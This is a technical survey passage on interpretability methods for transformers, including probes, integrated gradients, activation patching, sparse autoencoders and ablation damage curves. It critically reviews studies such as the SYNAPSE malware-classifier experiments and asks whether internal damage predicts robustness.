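Fan and colleagues ran another check by comparing the rankings from six methods on three language models. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons. The method that agreed most with the others was also one of the simplest, and required no probe. It takes a neuron's average activation on examples with the property and subtracts its average on examples without it. The agreement suggests that the rankings are not just noise, but all six methods measure associations between activations and labels, so they could all highly rank a neuron that the model never uses.

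### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients come closer to measuring what the model uses. The analyst chooses a measure of the output, $m$, usually the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one. To score each activation $v$, she computes the gradient of $m$ with respect to $v$, which shows how much $m$ would change if $v$ changed slightly, and multiplies it by $v$ minus a baseline such as zero. One backward pass is enough to score every neuron.

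This can fail badly when a neuron's effect has levelled off. Suppose $m = \min(v, 1)$ and $v = 2$. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero, yet setting it to zero would lower $m$ from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight path from the baseline $v'$ to $v$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = (v - v') \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v' + \alpha (v - v')} d\alpha$$

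In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the amount by which $m$ would fall. In practice, analysts approximate the integral with a limited number of points, each requiring a separate backward pass.

Researchers developed integrated gradients to score inputs and have since extended it to internal activations in several ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. One moves the whole input from the baseline to its actual value, and the other holds the input fixed and moves only the internal activation. These versions give different scores and do not necessarily keep the original's mathematical guarantees. All versions assume that the baseline is a sensible point of comparison and that the states between it and the real activation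 are informative.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP, a method that needs less computation. It treats certain parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, as constants at their values for the current input. The rest of the model is then close enough to linear that a single backward pass is enough. They compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. RelP did better in almost all settings than integrated gradients, which used ten backward passes. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour on the task. The team helped to develop RelP, so an independent comparison would be useful.

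The choice of neurons also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, circuits built from the MLP's expanded vector were about 100 times smaller than those built from its compressed output. Arora and colleagues think this is because only the expanded vector's axes have a computational role of their own. The malware study ranked dimensions of the residual stream, so it may have missed a more concentrated set of neurons inside the MLPs.

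### Activation patching and its fast approximation

Activation patching measures the effect of a component by actually replacing its activation. The analyst needs a pair of inputs, an original $x$ and a counterfactual $x'$ that differs in the respect she wants to study. She runs the model on $x'$ and stores the activations. She then runs it on $x$ with one component's activation replaced by the stored value, and measures the change in the output:

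$$\mathrm{effect}(v) = m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big) - m(x)$$

A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the counterfactual, a third name replaces the second "John", so the sentence no longer shows whether Mary or John should receive the apple. If replacing one attention head's activation with its activation from the counterfactual makes the model lose its preference for "Mary", that head probably helps the model use the repeated name.

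The replacement is a value that the component actually takes on some input, so it is less artificial than zero. But the result depends heavily on the counterfactual. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that if the counterfactual contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random one, rather than naming the right person. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such analysis, says that researchers have stayed with a few standard tasks mainly because good pairs are hard to build from real data. For malware, an analyst might replace the file-renaming calls in a sequence with file-reading calls, but the result might be a sequence that no real program would produce.

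Exact patching is also slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every component. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 156 heads and MLPs, which is manageable. But there are 11,298 connections between them, and testing each one on 100 pairs of inputs would take more than a million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. The residual stream is a sum, so replacing the contribution that component $u$ makes to the input of a later component $w$ changes that input by $a_u(x') - a_u(x)$, where $a_u$ is the output of $u$. EAP multiplies this change by the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $w$:

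$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to w) = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_w}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) requires two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many connections the model has. Like a simple gradient, it works poorly where effects level off. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Mueller and colleagues used five points, while *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 30, which takes roughly six times as much computation. The version that interpolates between activations repeats the calculation at every layer, so five points in a 12-layer model require about 60 passes.

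EAP-IG still scores each connection separately, as exact patching does, so two heads can both get low scores if either can compensate for the loss of the other (the hydra effect).

### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes, gradients and patching can all rank ordinary neurons, but a neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. An SAE offers a different set of units to rank. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list:

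$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping few entries of $f$ active. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable property.

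In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank the features for a given label by how much each feature's average activation differs between positive and negative examples. They keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and train a linear probe on those alone. An analyst can also apply gradients or patching to the features.

Ranking features takes little compute once an SAE exists, but training one requires a large collection of activations. Developers have released SAEs for some open language models, including Gemma and Llama, but the owner of a private malware detector would probably have to train her own. The method assumes that the learned features include the property of interest, that the information lost in reconstruction is unimportant, and that the features are reasonably stable. However, SAEs trained from different random starts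 can learn different features.

### Which methods found the right parts

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares many of these methods on the same data. Its circuit test uses the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models tested are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small, and a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

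Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the whole model. At every size, it replaces everything outside the circuit $C$ with values from the counterfactual and computes faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit gives the correct answer as large an advantage as the full model does. The benchmark scores each method by the area between its faithfulness curve and 1, so a perfect method would score 0. For the model with a known circuit, it instead measures how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the others. The best score there is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

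| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
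| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs performed best on average across this measure and a related one that rewards parts which improve performance. However, plain EAP did better on the colour and science questions shown here. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly outside GPT-2. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, and they suspect that the effects of single connections poorly predict what happens when many change together.

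The benchmark's other main test concerns a named variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers copy the part of an activation that supposedly represents this variable from one question to another, and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. For answer position in Llama, the answer changed as expected in 77% of cases with directions trained for the purpose, 66% with selected neurons and 58% with selected SAE features, averaged over layers. Across the benchmark, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

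*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition on the same benchmark, which had no clear winner. Averaging scores from several methods often helped. One team improved several circuits by removing connections that had positive scores on one sample of the data and negative scores on another. On the colour questions in Llama, though, that team's result was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of ordinary EAP-IG. Nonlinear methods for locating variables also scored well, but Arad and colleagues warn that these methods may learn the variable themselves, as an overly flexible probe can.

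EAP-IG was still a strong baseline in 2026, when *Circuit Fingerprints* reported comparable results for a new method. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB, which would make it attractive because it also needs less compute. These rankings may not be final, since *CircuitKIT* notes that changing the kind of ablation used in the evaluation can reverse them.

A more basic limitation of MIB for robustness testing is that it emphasizes tasks the models perform well. Its variable test excludes examples that a model answers incorrectly. A method that finds the parts of a model that produce correct answers may be worse at finding the cause of an error. MIB also does not cover medical images or malware classifiers.

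### SAE features against plain probes

SAE features are calculated from a model's activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack. They could still make the relevant information easier for a probe to find, especially when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets using activations from Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

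The comparison simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test result when data were plentiful, and did not meaningfully improve it when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When the training data contained deliberately wrong labels, validation could not identify the best probe, and SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison.

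On eight datasets with distribution shift in the test examples, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes, although a feature that captures a real concept should survive a change of wording. One feature that appeared to represent living rooms identified mentions of them with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A readable description of a feature can therefore make the feature sound more general than it is.

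The study also shows how an uneven comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. On 19.6% of 60 datasets, SAE probes that used every token in a prompt beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a small attention mechanism.

Later work mostly agrees that ordinary probes outperform SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known true features, and ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on image data reached an F1 of about 0.998 and the best combination of SAE features reached 0.897, although the two did not receive the same supervision. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that ordinary probes can fail on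 new combinations of familiar properties when a model represents more properties than it has dimensions.

An analyst who already has labels for the property she wants to detect should therefore start with an ordinary probe. SAEs are still useful for exploration. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature for punctuation to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI-generated text, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw in the dataset, but the SAE had given them a readable feature without anyone having to suspect punctuation first.

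### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the tester wants to know and what she already has.

| Question | Method to try first | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations contain information about this label? | Linear probe on standardised activations, with a control task | The model may not use the information |
| Which neurons affect this output? | Integrated gradients or RelP | The scores are approximations and can depend on the baseline |
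| Which heads and connections produce this behaviour? | EAP-IG | It works best with well-matched pairs and can miss parts that compensate for each other |
| How much does this particular component matter? | Exact activation patching | It is slow for large searches, and the answer depends on the counterfactual |
| What might the model rely on that nobody has suspected? | SAE features | They are costly to train and may miss or misdescribe the property |

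When a classifier has a known dangerous failure, such as missing ransomware, a tester can sensibly start by ranking its MLP neurons by the gradients of the ransomware logit. A probe for the same class gives a second ranking and takes little compute. If the rankings disagree, the tester should give more weight to the gradients, because the probe doesn't measure effects on the output.

She can then check the leading candidates by exact patching. Testing 50 neurons on 100 pairs of inputs takes about 5,000 runs, compared with nearly 3.7 million for all the MLP neurons in BERT. Another 50 neurons, chosen at random from further down the list, make a useful comparison. If their effects are as large as those of the leading candidates, the ranking does not show what the decision depends on.

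## Disturbing those parts and measuring the damage

A ranking is only a prediction about which neurons the model depends on. The tester checks it by changing the activations of the top-ranked neurons while the model runs and measuring how far performance falls. The conclusion depends heavily on the replacement values and on the baseline used to judge the damage.

### Ways to disturb an activation

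Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 from one input to the next. Any information it carries about the input lies in that variation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This removes the variation but also the constant 5, which later layers may need like a bias term. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, its average over a reference set, so it removes the variation with a much smaller change. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another randomly chosen input, perhaps 4.3, so the neuron has a realistic value from the wrong input.

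Noise and dropout leave some of the signal in place. Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the activation. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability $p$ and enlarges the survivors to make up for the loss:

$$\tilde a = \frac{m}{1-p}\,a, \qquad m = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } m = 1$$

Dropout with $p = 0.1$ turns an activation of 5 into either 0 or about 5.6, and with $p = 0.6$ into either 0 or 12.5. The average is 5 in both cases. Engineers use dropout during training so that a network does not rely too much on any one neuron, and they normally switch it off afterwards.

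Zero ablation reasonably imitates a component that has failed completely. Mean or resample ablation is usually better for testing whether the model uses the information a neuron carries, because less of the damage comes from removing the neuron's average activation.

### Drawing a damage curve

To draw a damage curve, the tester silences a growing share of the neurons in order of rank and plots performance against the share silenced. She should use the same test items at every point and mark the score expected from guessing, because the curve will usually level off near it. She also needs this score to compare models. If accuracy on a balanced two-way task falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the model has lost 22% of its accuracy but half of its advantage over guessing.

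A single number can summarise the curve. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, describe one such measure for experiments that remove words from a text, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[f(x) - f(x_{1..k})\big] \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer, $f(x_{1..k})$ is the probability of that answer after removing the $k$ most important words, and the brackets mean an average over all texts. The same sum works for neurons. A high value means performance fell early, but the measure hides sudden collapses, so a tester should still show the whole curve.

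The curve also needs a control, usually a second curve made by disturbing the same numbers of randomly chosen neurons. If both curves fall steeply, the model is fragile to any damage on that scale, and the ranking adds almost no information.

Random neurons are not always a fair comparison. If the top-ranked neurons have activations around 5 and the others around 0.5, zeroing the top ones changes the model's internal state about ten times as much. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control that avoids this problem. It studies MambaVision, an image model that combines attention with Mamba layers, another mechanism for carrying information along a sequence. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar x$ adds a perturbation $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. The control instead adds $\Delta$ with its entries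 shuffled between dimensions. The shuffled version has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

Kousar and Zia tested both versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled control did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, so the test can detect lost information where it matters. The contrast is partly because each MambaVision block does little by itself. When Kousar and Zia scaled the differences by the size of the damage, MambaVision was comparable in accuracy to Swin-T, another attention-only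 model.

One random control is also not enough. For a single block, the damage varied by 0.10 to 0.24 points between shuffles, which is large next to an average effect of 0.34, so Kousar and Zia averaged ten shuffles. Repeating the control need not take much computing time, since one pass over all 50,000 images took about two minutes on Nvidia T4 cards, which are modest by current standards.

Removing all the blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately. The remaining blocks evidently made up for one missing block much better than for many. A tester therefore cannot calculate a damage curve by adding up the effects of individual neurons.

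### The damage curves in the SYNAPSE study

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues measured this kind of damage in four malware classifiers and one emotion classifier. The malware models are BERT, BigBird, Longformer and DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers. The emotion model is another BERT, which labels text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise.

The *SYNAPSE* protocol has six steps:

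1. Rank the neurons on held-out data by the weights of a linear probe, both globally and for each label.
2. Choose a fraction $p$ and select the top $k$ neurons.
3. Attach hooks to the model. These are small pieces of code that set the selected activations to zero during a run.
4. Run the model on the test set and record its score.
5. Remove the hooks.
6. Run the model again to confirm that its original score returns.

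In the second step, choosing 5% of the neurons gives $k = \lfloor 0.05 \times 768 \times 12 \rfloor = 460$ for a 12-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers, and 230 for the six-layer DistilBERT. A tester can also select only from the last layer, where 5% is 38 neurons.

The malware models had the following F1 scores as the study silenced more of the globally top-ranked neurons.

| Model | None | 5% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
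|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.575 | 0.482 | 0.147 |
| BigBird | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.581 | 0.246 | 0.079 |
| DistilBERT | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Longformer | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.768 | 0.535 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

No model lost much with 20% of its neurons silenced. BigBird and Longformer declined from about 30% onwards, while DistilBERT's score did not change until more than half of its neurons were silenced. The emotion model's score fell from 0.860 to 0.300 with 60% silenced.

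The 0.079 in the last column means the model had probably stopped distinguishing between programs. If a classifier gives every item the same label, and that label is correct for a share $s$ of the items, its F1 score weighted by label frequency is $2s^2/(1+s)$, which is 0.079 when $s = 0.22$.

The results for individual labels varied more between models. This experiment silenced the neurons that the probe ranked highest for one label. By the end, the score on the malicious program TheTick was zero in BERT and BigBird but 0.730 in DistilBERT. The score on normal activity was zero in DistilBERT and 0.923 in BERT. Ransomware detection still scored 0.909 in DistilBERT but failed completely in Longformer.

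Some of these collapses extended beyond the targeted label. When BigBird's final score on TheTick was zero, its overall score was 0.034, which is what a model would get by giving every item the same label when only 14% of them carry it. Earlier on the same curve, silencing 40% of the top neurons for TheTick barely affected scores on the other labels, which is better evidence that BigBird processes this label differently.

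The study also disturbed the output layer. When 8 was added to the logit for normal activity, the share of items labelled normal ranged from 18% for DistilBERT to 52% for Longformer. Adding 8 to a logit multiplies the odds of that label against any other by about 3,000, though Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues describe such manipulations as small. A change to the final layer's weights made BigBird predict the target label 76% of the time and cut its accuracy to 0.38, while Longformer still had an accuracy of 0.82. Changing only the final layer's bias terms had little effect. In the emotion model, the most aggressive weight change lowered F1 from 0.860 to 0.492.

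### How far the results support the conclusions

From these experiments, Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues conclude that transformers have a "consistent, domain-independent organization of internal representations", with information spread over broad, overlapping sets of neurons. They infer this mainly from how gradually the curves fall. A sharp early drop would have suggested that the model relied on a few neurons.

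A gradual curve could also mean that the probe ranked the wrong neurons. The study reports no control that silenced random neurons, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking was better than chance. Even with that control, if both curves were gradual, a small critical group could still exist that neither selection had found. Ranking the neurons another way, for example by gradients, would help test for one.

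Some models do depend on a few critical neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that masking a few neurons made a 72-billion-parameter language model collapse, and that performance broke down in sharp transitions. The critical neurons were mostly in the outer layers, particularly in the part of the MLP that compresses its expanded vector. The paper studied models that generate text and used a different method to find the neurons, so its result does not show that the malware classifiers have a similar weakness. It is evidence against any general claim that transformers spread their information safely over many neurons.

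The most direct comparison between domains in the *SYNAPSE* study weakens its claim of a domain-independent pattern. The malware BERT and the emotion BERT have the same number of layers and the same vector length, but they responded differently when neurons were silenced. The malware model lost 16% of its score with half of its neurons silenced and 29% with three quarters silenced, while the emotion model lost 65% with 60% silenced. With one emotion model and only BERT-type encoders, the study could not have established such a pattern even if the two models had responded similarly.

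The test sets were also very small. The study does not give the number of items, but in the emotion experiments it reports 8 changed predictions as 16% and 29 as 58%, which implies 50 items. Accuracies in the malware experiments move in steps of 0.02, which is also consistent with 50 items. With 50 items and a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.06. Differences between points on one curve are somewhat more precise if the items stay the same, but BigBird's rise from 0.785 to 0.832 is only two or three items. Each malware label has ten items on average, so the class-level scores are even less certain.

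The study's figures disagree in several places. BigBird's undisturbed score is 0.831 in one table and 0.785 in another, although the protocol's last step is meant to confirm that the score stays the same. In an experiment with random noise added to the inputs, the BERT and DistilBERT scores are identical to four decimal places at every noise level, which looks like a copying error. According to the text, BigBird's performance collapses above a noise level of about 0.6, but in the table its score is the same at 1.0 as at 0.1.

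DistilBERT's flat curve may not be reliable. The study left DistilBERT out of one output-layer experiment because the probe had assigned zero importance to all of its neurons. If the silencing experiment used the same probe, it silenced the neurons in an arbitrary order. The curve could still be genuine, because *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) disturbed a DistilBERT model that finds named entities in text, one layer at a time, and found that at least one kind of disturbance had virtually no effect in the later layers. But when silencing more than 2,000 neurons does not change a score at all, a tester should first check that the hooks changed the logits. The *SYNAPSE* protocol does not check whether the intervention worked, only that the model recovers afterwards.

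The data still support some narrower conclusions. BERT, BigBird and Longformer seem to tolerate losing the 20% of neurons that the probe ranked highest, although a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. BigBird and Longformer fail once most of their neurons are silenced, and silencing neurons affects different labels in different models. Anyone using the protocol can keep its six steps and add random controls and a much larger test set.

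### Dropout in 19 models

Dropout disturbs neurons at random, so it avoids the problem of a poor ranking. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, trained 19 small transformers (about 4 million to 355 million parameters) on two tasks and then switched dropout back on. The models had to judge whether an answer to a factual question about a short passage was correct in the memory task, and whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the right one in the reasoning task. Half the items in each task were true and half false, so guessing would score 0.50.

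They ran each model 100 times on the test set at each of five settings, with different random neurons missing each time. They recorded the average accuracy and how much it varied between runs. The averages for all 19 models were:

| Dropout in attention / in the MLPs | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None / none | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
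| 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

In Caiado and Hahsler's experiments, heavy dropout removed nearly all of the models' ability on the memory task, and applying it only to the MLPs did almost as much damage as applying it everywhere. They suggest that reasoning relies on more redundant representations than memory, because memory accuracy fell by 27 points and reasoning accuracy by only one. Their table doesn't support this, because the models were already guessing on the reasoning task before any dropout and had no accuracy above chance to lose.

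Mild dropout usually had little effect on accuracy. Ten of the 19 models were more accurate without it. The largest loss was in a RoBERTa model already specialised for question answering, whose accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497, roughly the level of guessing. A loss that large is surprising, because models commonly train with dropout at 0.1. The researchers attribute it to the specialisation, but they used only one random seed, so another training run might not show the same loss.

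Stable accuracy can also be misleading. GPT-Neo's accuracy did not vary at all between runs with mild dropout, but a model that gave the same answer to every question would be just as stable. The variation between runs also doesn't measure the uncertainty due to a small test set. The abstract refers to 1,000 test samples, but Caiado and Hahsler used 800 of them for training and tested on 200. With an accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.03, and repeated runs on the same 200 items don't reduce it. The study is also inconsistent about its main result, the memory loss under high dropout, which the conclusion gives as 8.7 points.

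### Activations that the model has never met

Replacing activations with realistic values instead of zeros can still cause distributional shock, where part of the damage comes from putting the model into an unfamiliar state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each coordinate is normal by itself. The same can happen when a tester resamples some neurons and leaves the rest alone. Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in real networks with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's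 reconstruction of them.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If a later layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$ and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output stays the same. Other shifts can activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs. For example, silencing a neuron might break a malware classifier by triggering a computation that its normal decisions don't use, and the tester would wrongly conclude that detection depended on the neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several interventions for this reason. If a component is responsible for a behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and restoring its normal activation in a disturbed run should bring the behaviour back, while restoring unrelated activations should not.

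Unfamiliar states are an even bigger problem when a tester compares models, because the same operation may push one model much further from its normal states than another. Crothers and colleagues showed this by masking the words of input texts, from most important to least, and noting when the classifier changed its answer. On Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa had almost equal F1 scores, 0.903 and 0.907. But BERT's answer stayed the same throughout the masking on only 9% of the texts, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. Masking also moved BERT's internal representations further from their usual average than it moved RoBERTa's.

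Over 90% of the comments were harmless, and a harmless comment remains harmless when words are removed, so keeping the same answer was often right. These figures therefore don't mean that RoBERTa was the worse model or that its explanations were less accurate. Confidence also didn't fall steadily as words were removed. In one film review, removing three words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but removing two more raised it to 95%.

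Crothers and colleagues' argument also applies to damage curves, although they did not silence neurons. Silencing 20 per cent of neurons in both BERT and Longformer may not disturb the two models equally. If BERT loses less performance, it might be more robust, or its silenced neurons might already have been closer to zero.

A tester can measure how unusual the disturbed states are by comparing them with normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3, one of Google's open language models, comparing the activations' direction, using cosine similarity, and their length. Across 3,000 trials, 90% of natural pairs had a length ratio between 0.90 and 1.11, and the disturbed activations stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. Their cosine similarities were above 0.99, which is less conclusive because the natural range began at 0.997. The best evidence came from a control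 at the next position in the text. The disturbance there was about as unusual but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so unfamiliarity alone could not explain the result.

Silencing a large share of a model distorts its vectors much more than silencing a small share. If all the dimensions of a vector are equally large, zeroing half of them reduces both the length ratio and the cosine similarity to the original to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, while zeroing 5% leaves both at about 0.97. The part of a damage curve where only a small share is silenced is therefore usually the most informative about how the intact model works, and the part where a large share is silenced is mainly relevant to severe faults.

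### Whether internal damage predicts failures on real inputs

A hospital or security firm mostly wants to know how well a model will perform on difficult inputs. If the damage from disturbing a model's internal parts predicted this, a tester could identify a fragile model before collecting data from every new hospital.

The *SYNAPSE* study also attacked the malware models with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which provides an unplanned test. FGSM uses the gradient to shift each number in the input embeddings in the direction that increases the model's error. The losses below compare the reported scores with each model's undisturbed score. The study's own percentages for FGSM are much smaller and do not match its scores.

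| Model | Loss with half of the neurons silenced | Loss under the strongest FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0% | 54% |
| BERT | 16% | 56% |
| BigBird | 26% | 42% |
| Longformer | 37% | 37% |

FGSM did the most damage to the two models that silencing had damaged least. One of them was DistilBERT, so a buyer who chose it for its flat damage curve would have been more vulnerable to this attack than with either of the other two models. Four models and about 50 items are too few to establish a general rule, and the altered embeddings may not match any real sequence of system calls.

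Larger studies of language models have had more encouraging results for predicting whether attacks succeed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of several kinds of internal tampering, including pruning, correlated with the success of held-out adversarial inputs.

Some attacks also seem to exploit identifiable weak points inside the model. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) examined massive activations, which are a few values inside a vision transformer that are far larger than the rest. Adversarial images changed these activations strongly in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used image models, which suggests that the attacks exploited them. The evidence was weaker for DeiT-III, where the activations differed only slightly between ordinary and adversarial images, mostly in the last few layers. A tester could therefore check whether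 an attack changes the activations of neurons that mattered in an ablation test, but the results may differ between models.

For natural distribution shift, the most relevant results come from comparing circuits instead of damaging them. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class in each of several visual styles, such as photographs and sketches. Their score is high if a class keeps the same circuit across styles and different classes have different circuits:

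$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and $c$ is the number of classes. With two classes, if the same-class similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the cross-class similarities are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

On a dataset with four styles, they ranked 48 image models by this score and by accuracy on a style the models had not seen in training. The rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations. This is a strong result, but the models came from four architectures, only one of which was a transformer. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between architectures, which are visible without examining any circuits. A correlation among the transformers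 alone would be more useful to someone choosing between them.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) predicted whether a language model's individual answers would be correct. The study first identified the internal variables that the model used to solve a task on familiar inputs, then checked whether the model computed the same variables on unfamiliar ones. Across five tasks, these variables predicted correctness better than other internal features did, especially under distribution shift. This supports using interventions to choose which parts to monitor, although the predictions did not use the size of the damage.

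A correlation between internal structure and robustness doesn't mean that changing one will change the other. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tested this in vision transformers by altering their attention patterns by increasing amounts and comparing runs with the same random seed. The largest alteration shifted the patterns by half the difference between models trained in two different ways. Robustness to distribution shift did not change with them, judged by a threshold of one percentage point that the researchers had set in advance.

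None of these studies silenced a model's neurons and then tested whether the damage predicted the model's losses under natural shift. A tester with several candidate models can check this by ranking them on both measures. She should also compare adversarial inputs with random edits, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 by substituting random words at the same rate as an attack. The number of models matters as much as the number of test items, because unrelated rankings of a few models can agree by chance. The probability of perfect agreement is one in six with three models and one in 24 with four.

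## Repeating the analysis with new samples and retrained models

A ranking, circuit or damage curve usually comes from one analysis of one trained model. The result may depend partly on which inputs were sampled and partly on the random start of the model's training. A tester can check the effect of the inputs by analysing the same model again with new ones. She can check the effect of the random start by analysing a refit, which is the same architecture trained again on the same data from a different start.

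Analysts should repeat an analysis with new samples and with retrained models before claiming that a finding transfers. If a circuit changes when an analyst draws another thousand prompts from the same source, she can't conclude anything about another company's model from the circuit's absence there.

### New inputs from the same source

Most of the evidence on repeated analyses concerns circuits in language models. Analysts typically score each connection on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections that score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much these scores vary between prompts. When the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small was computed exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation, it often exceeded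 the mean.

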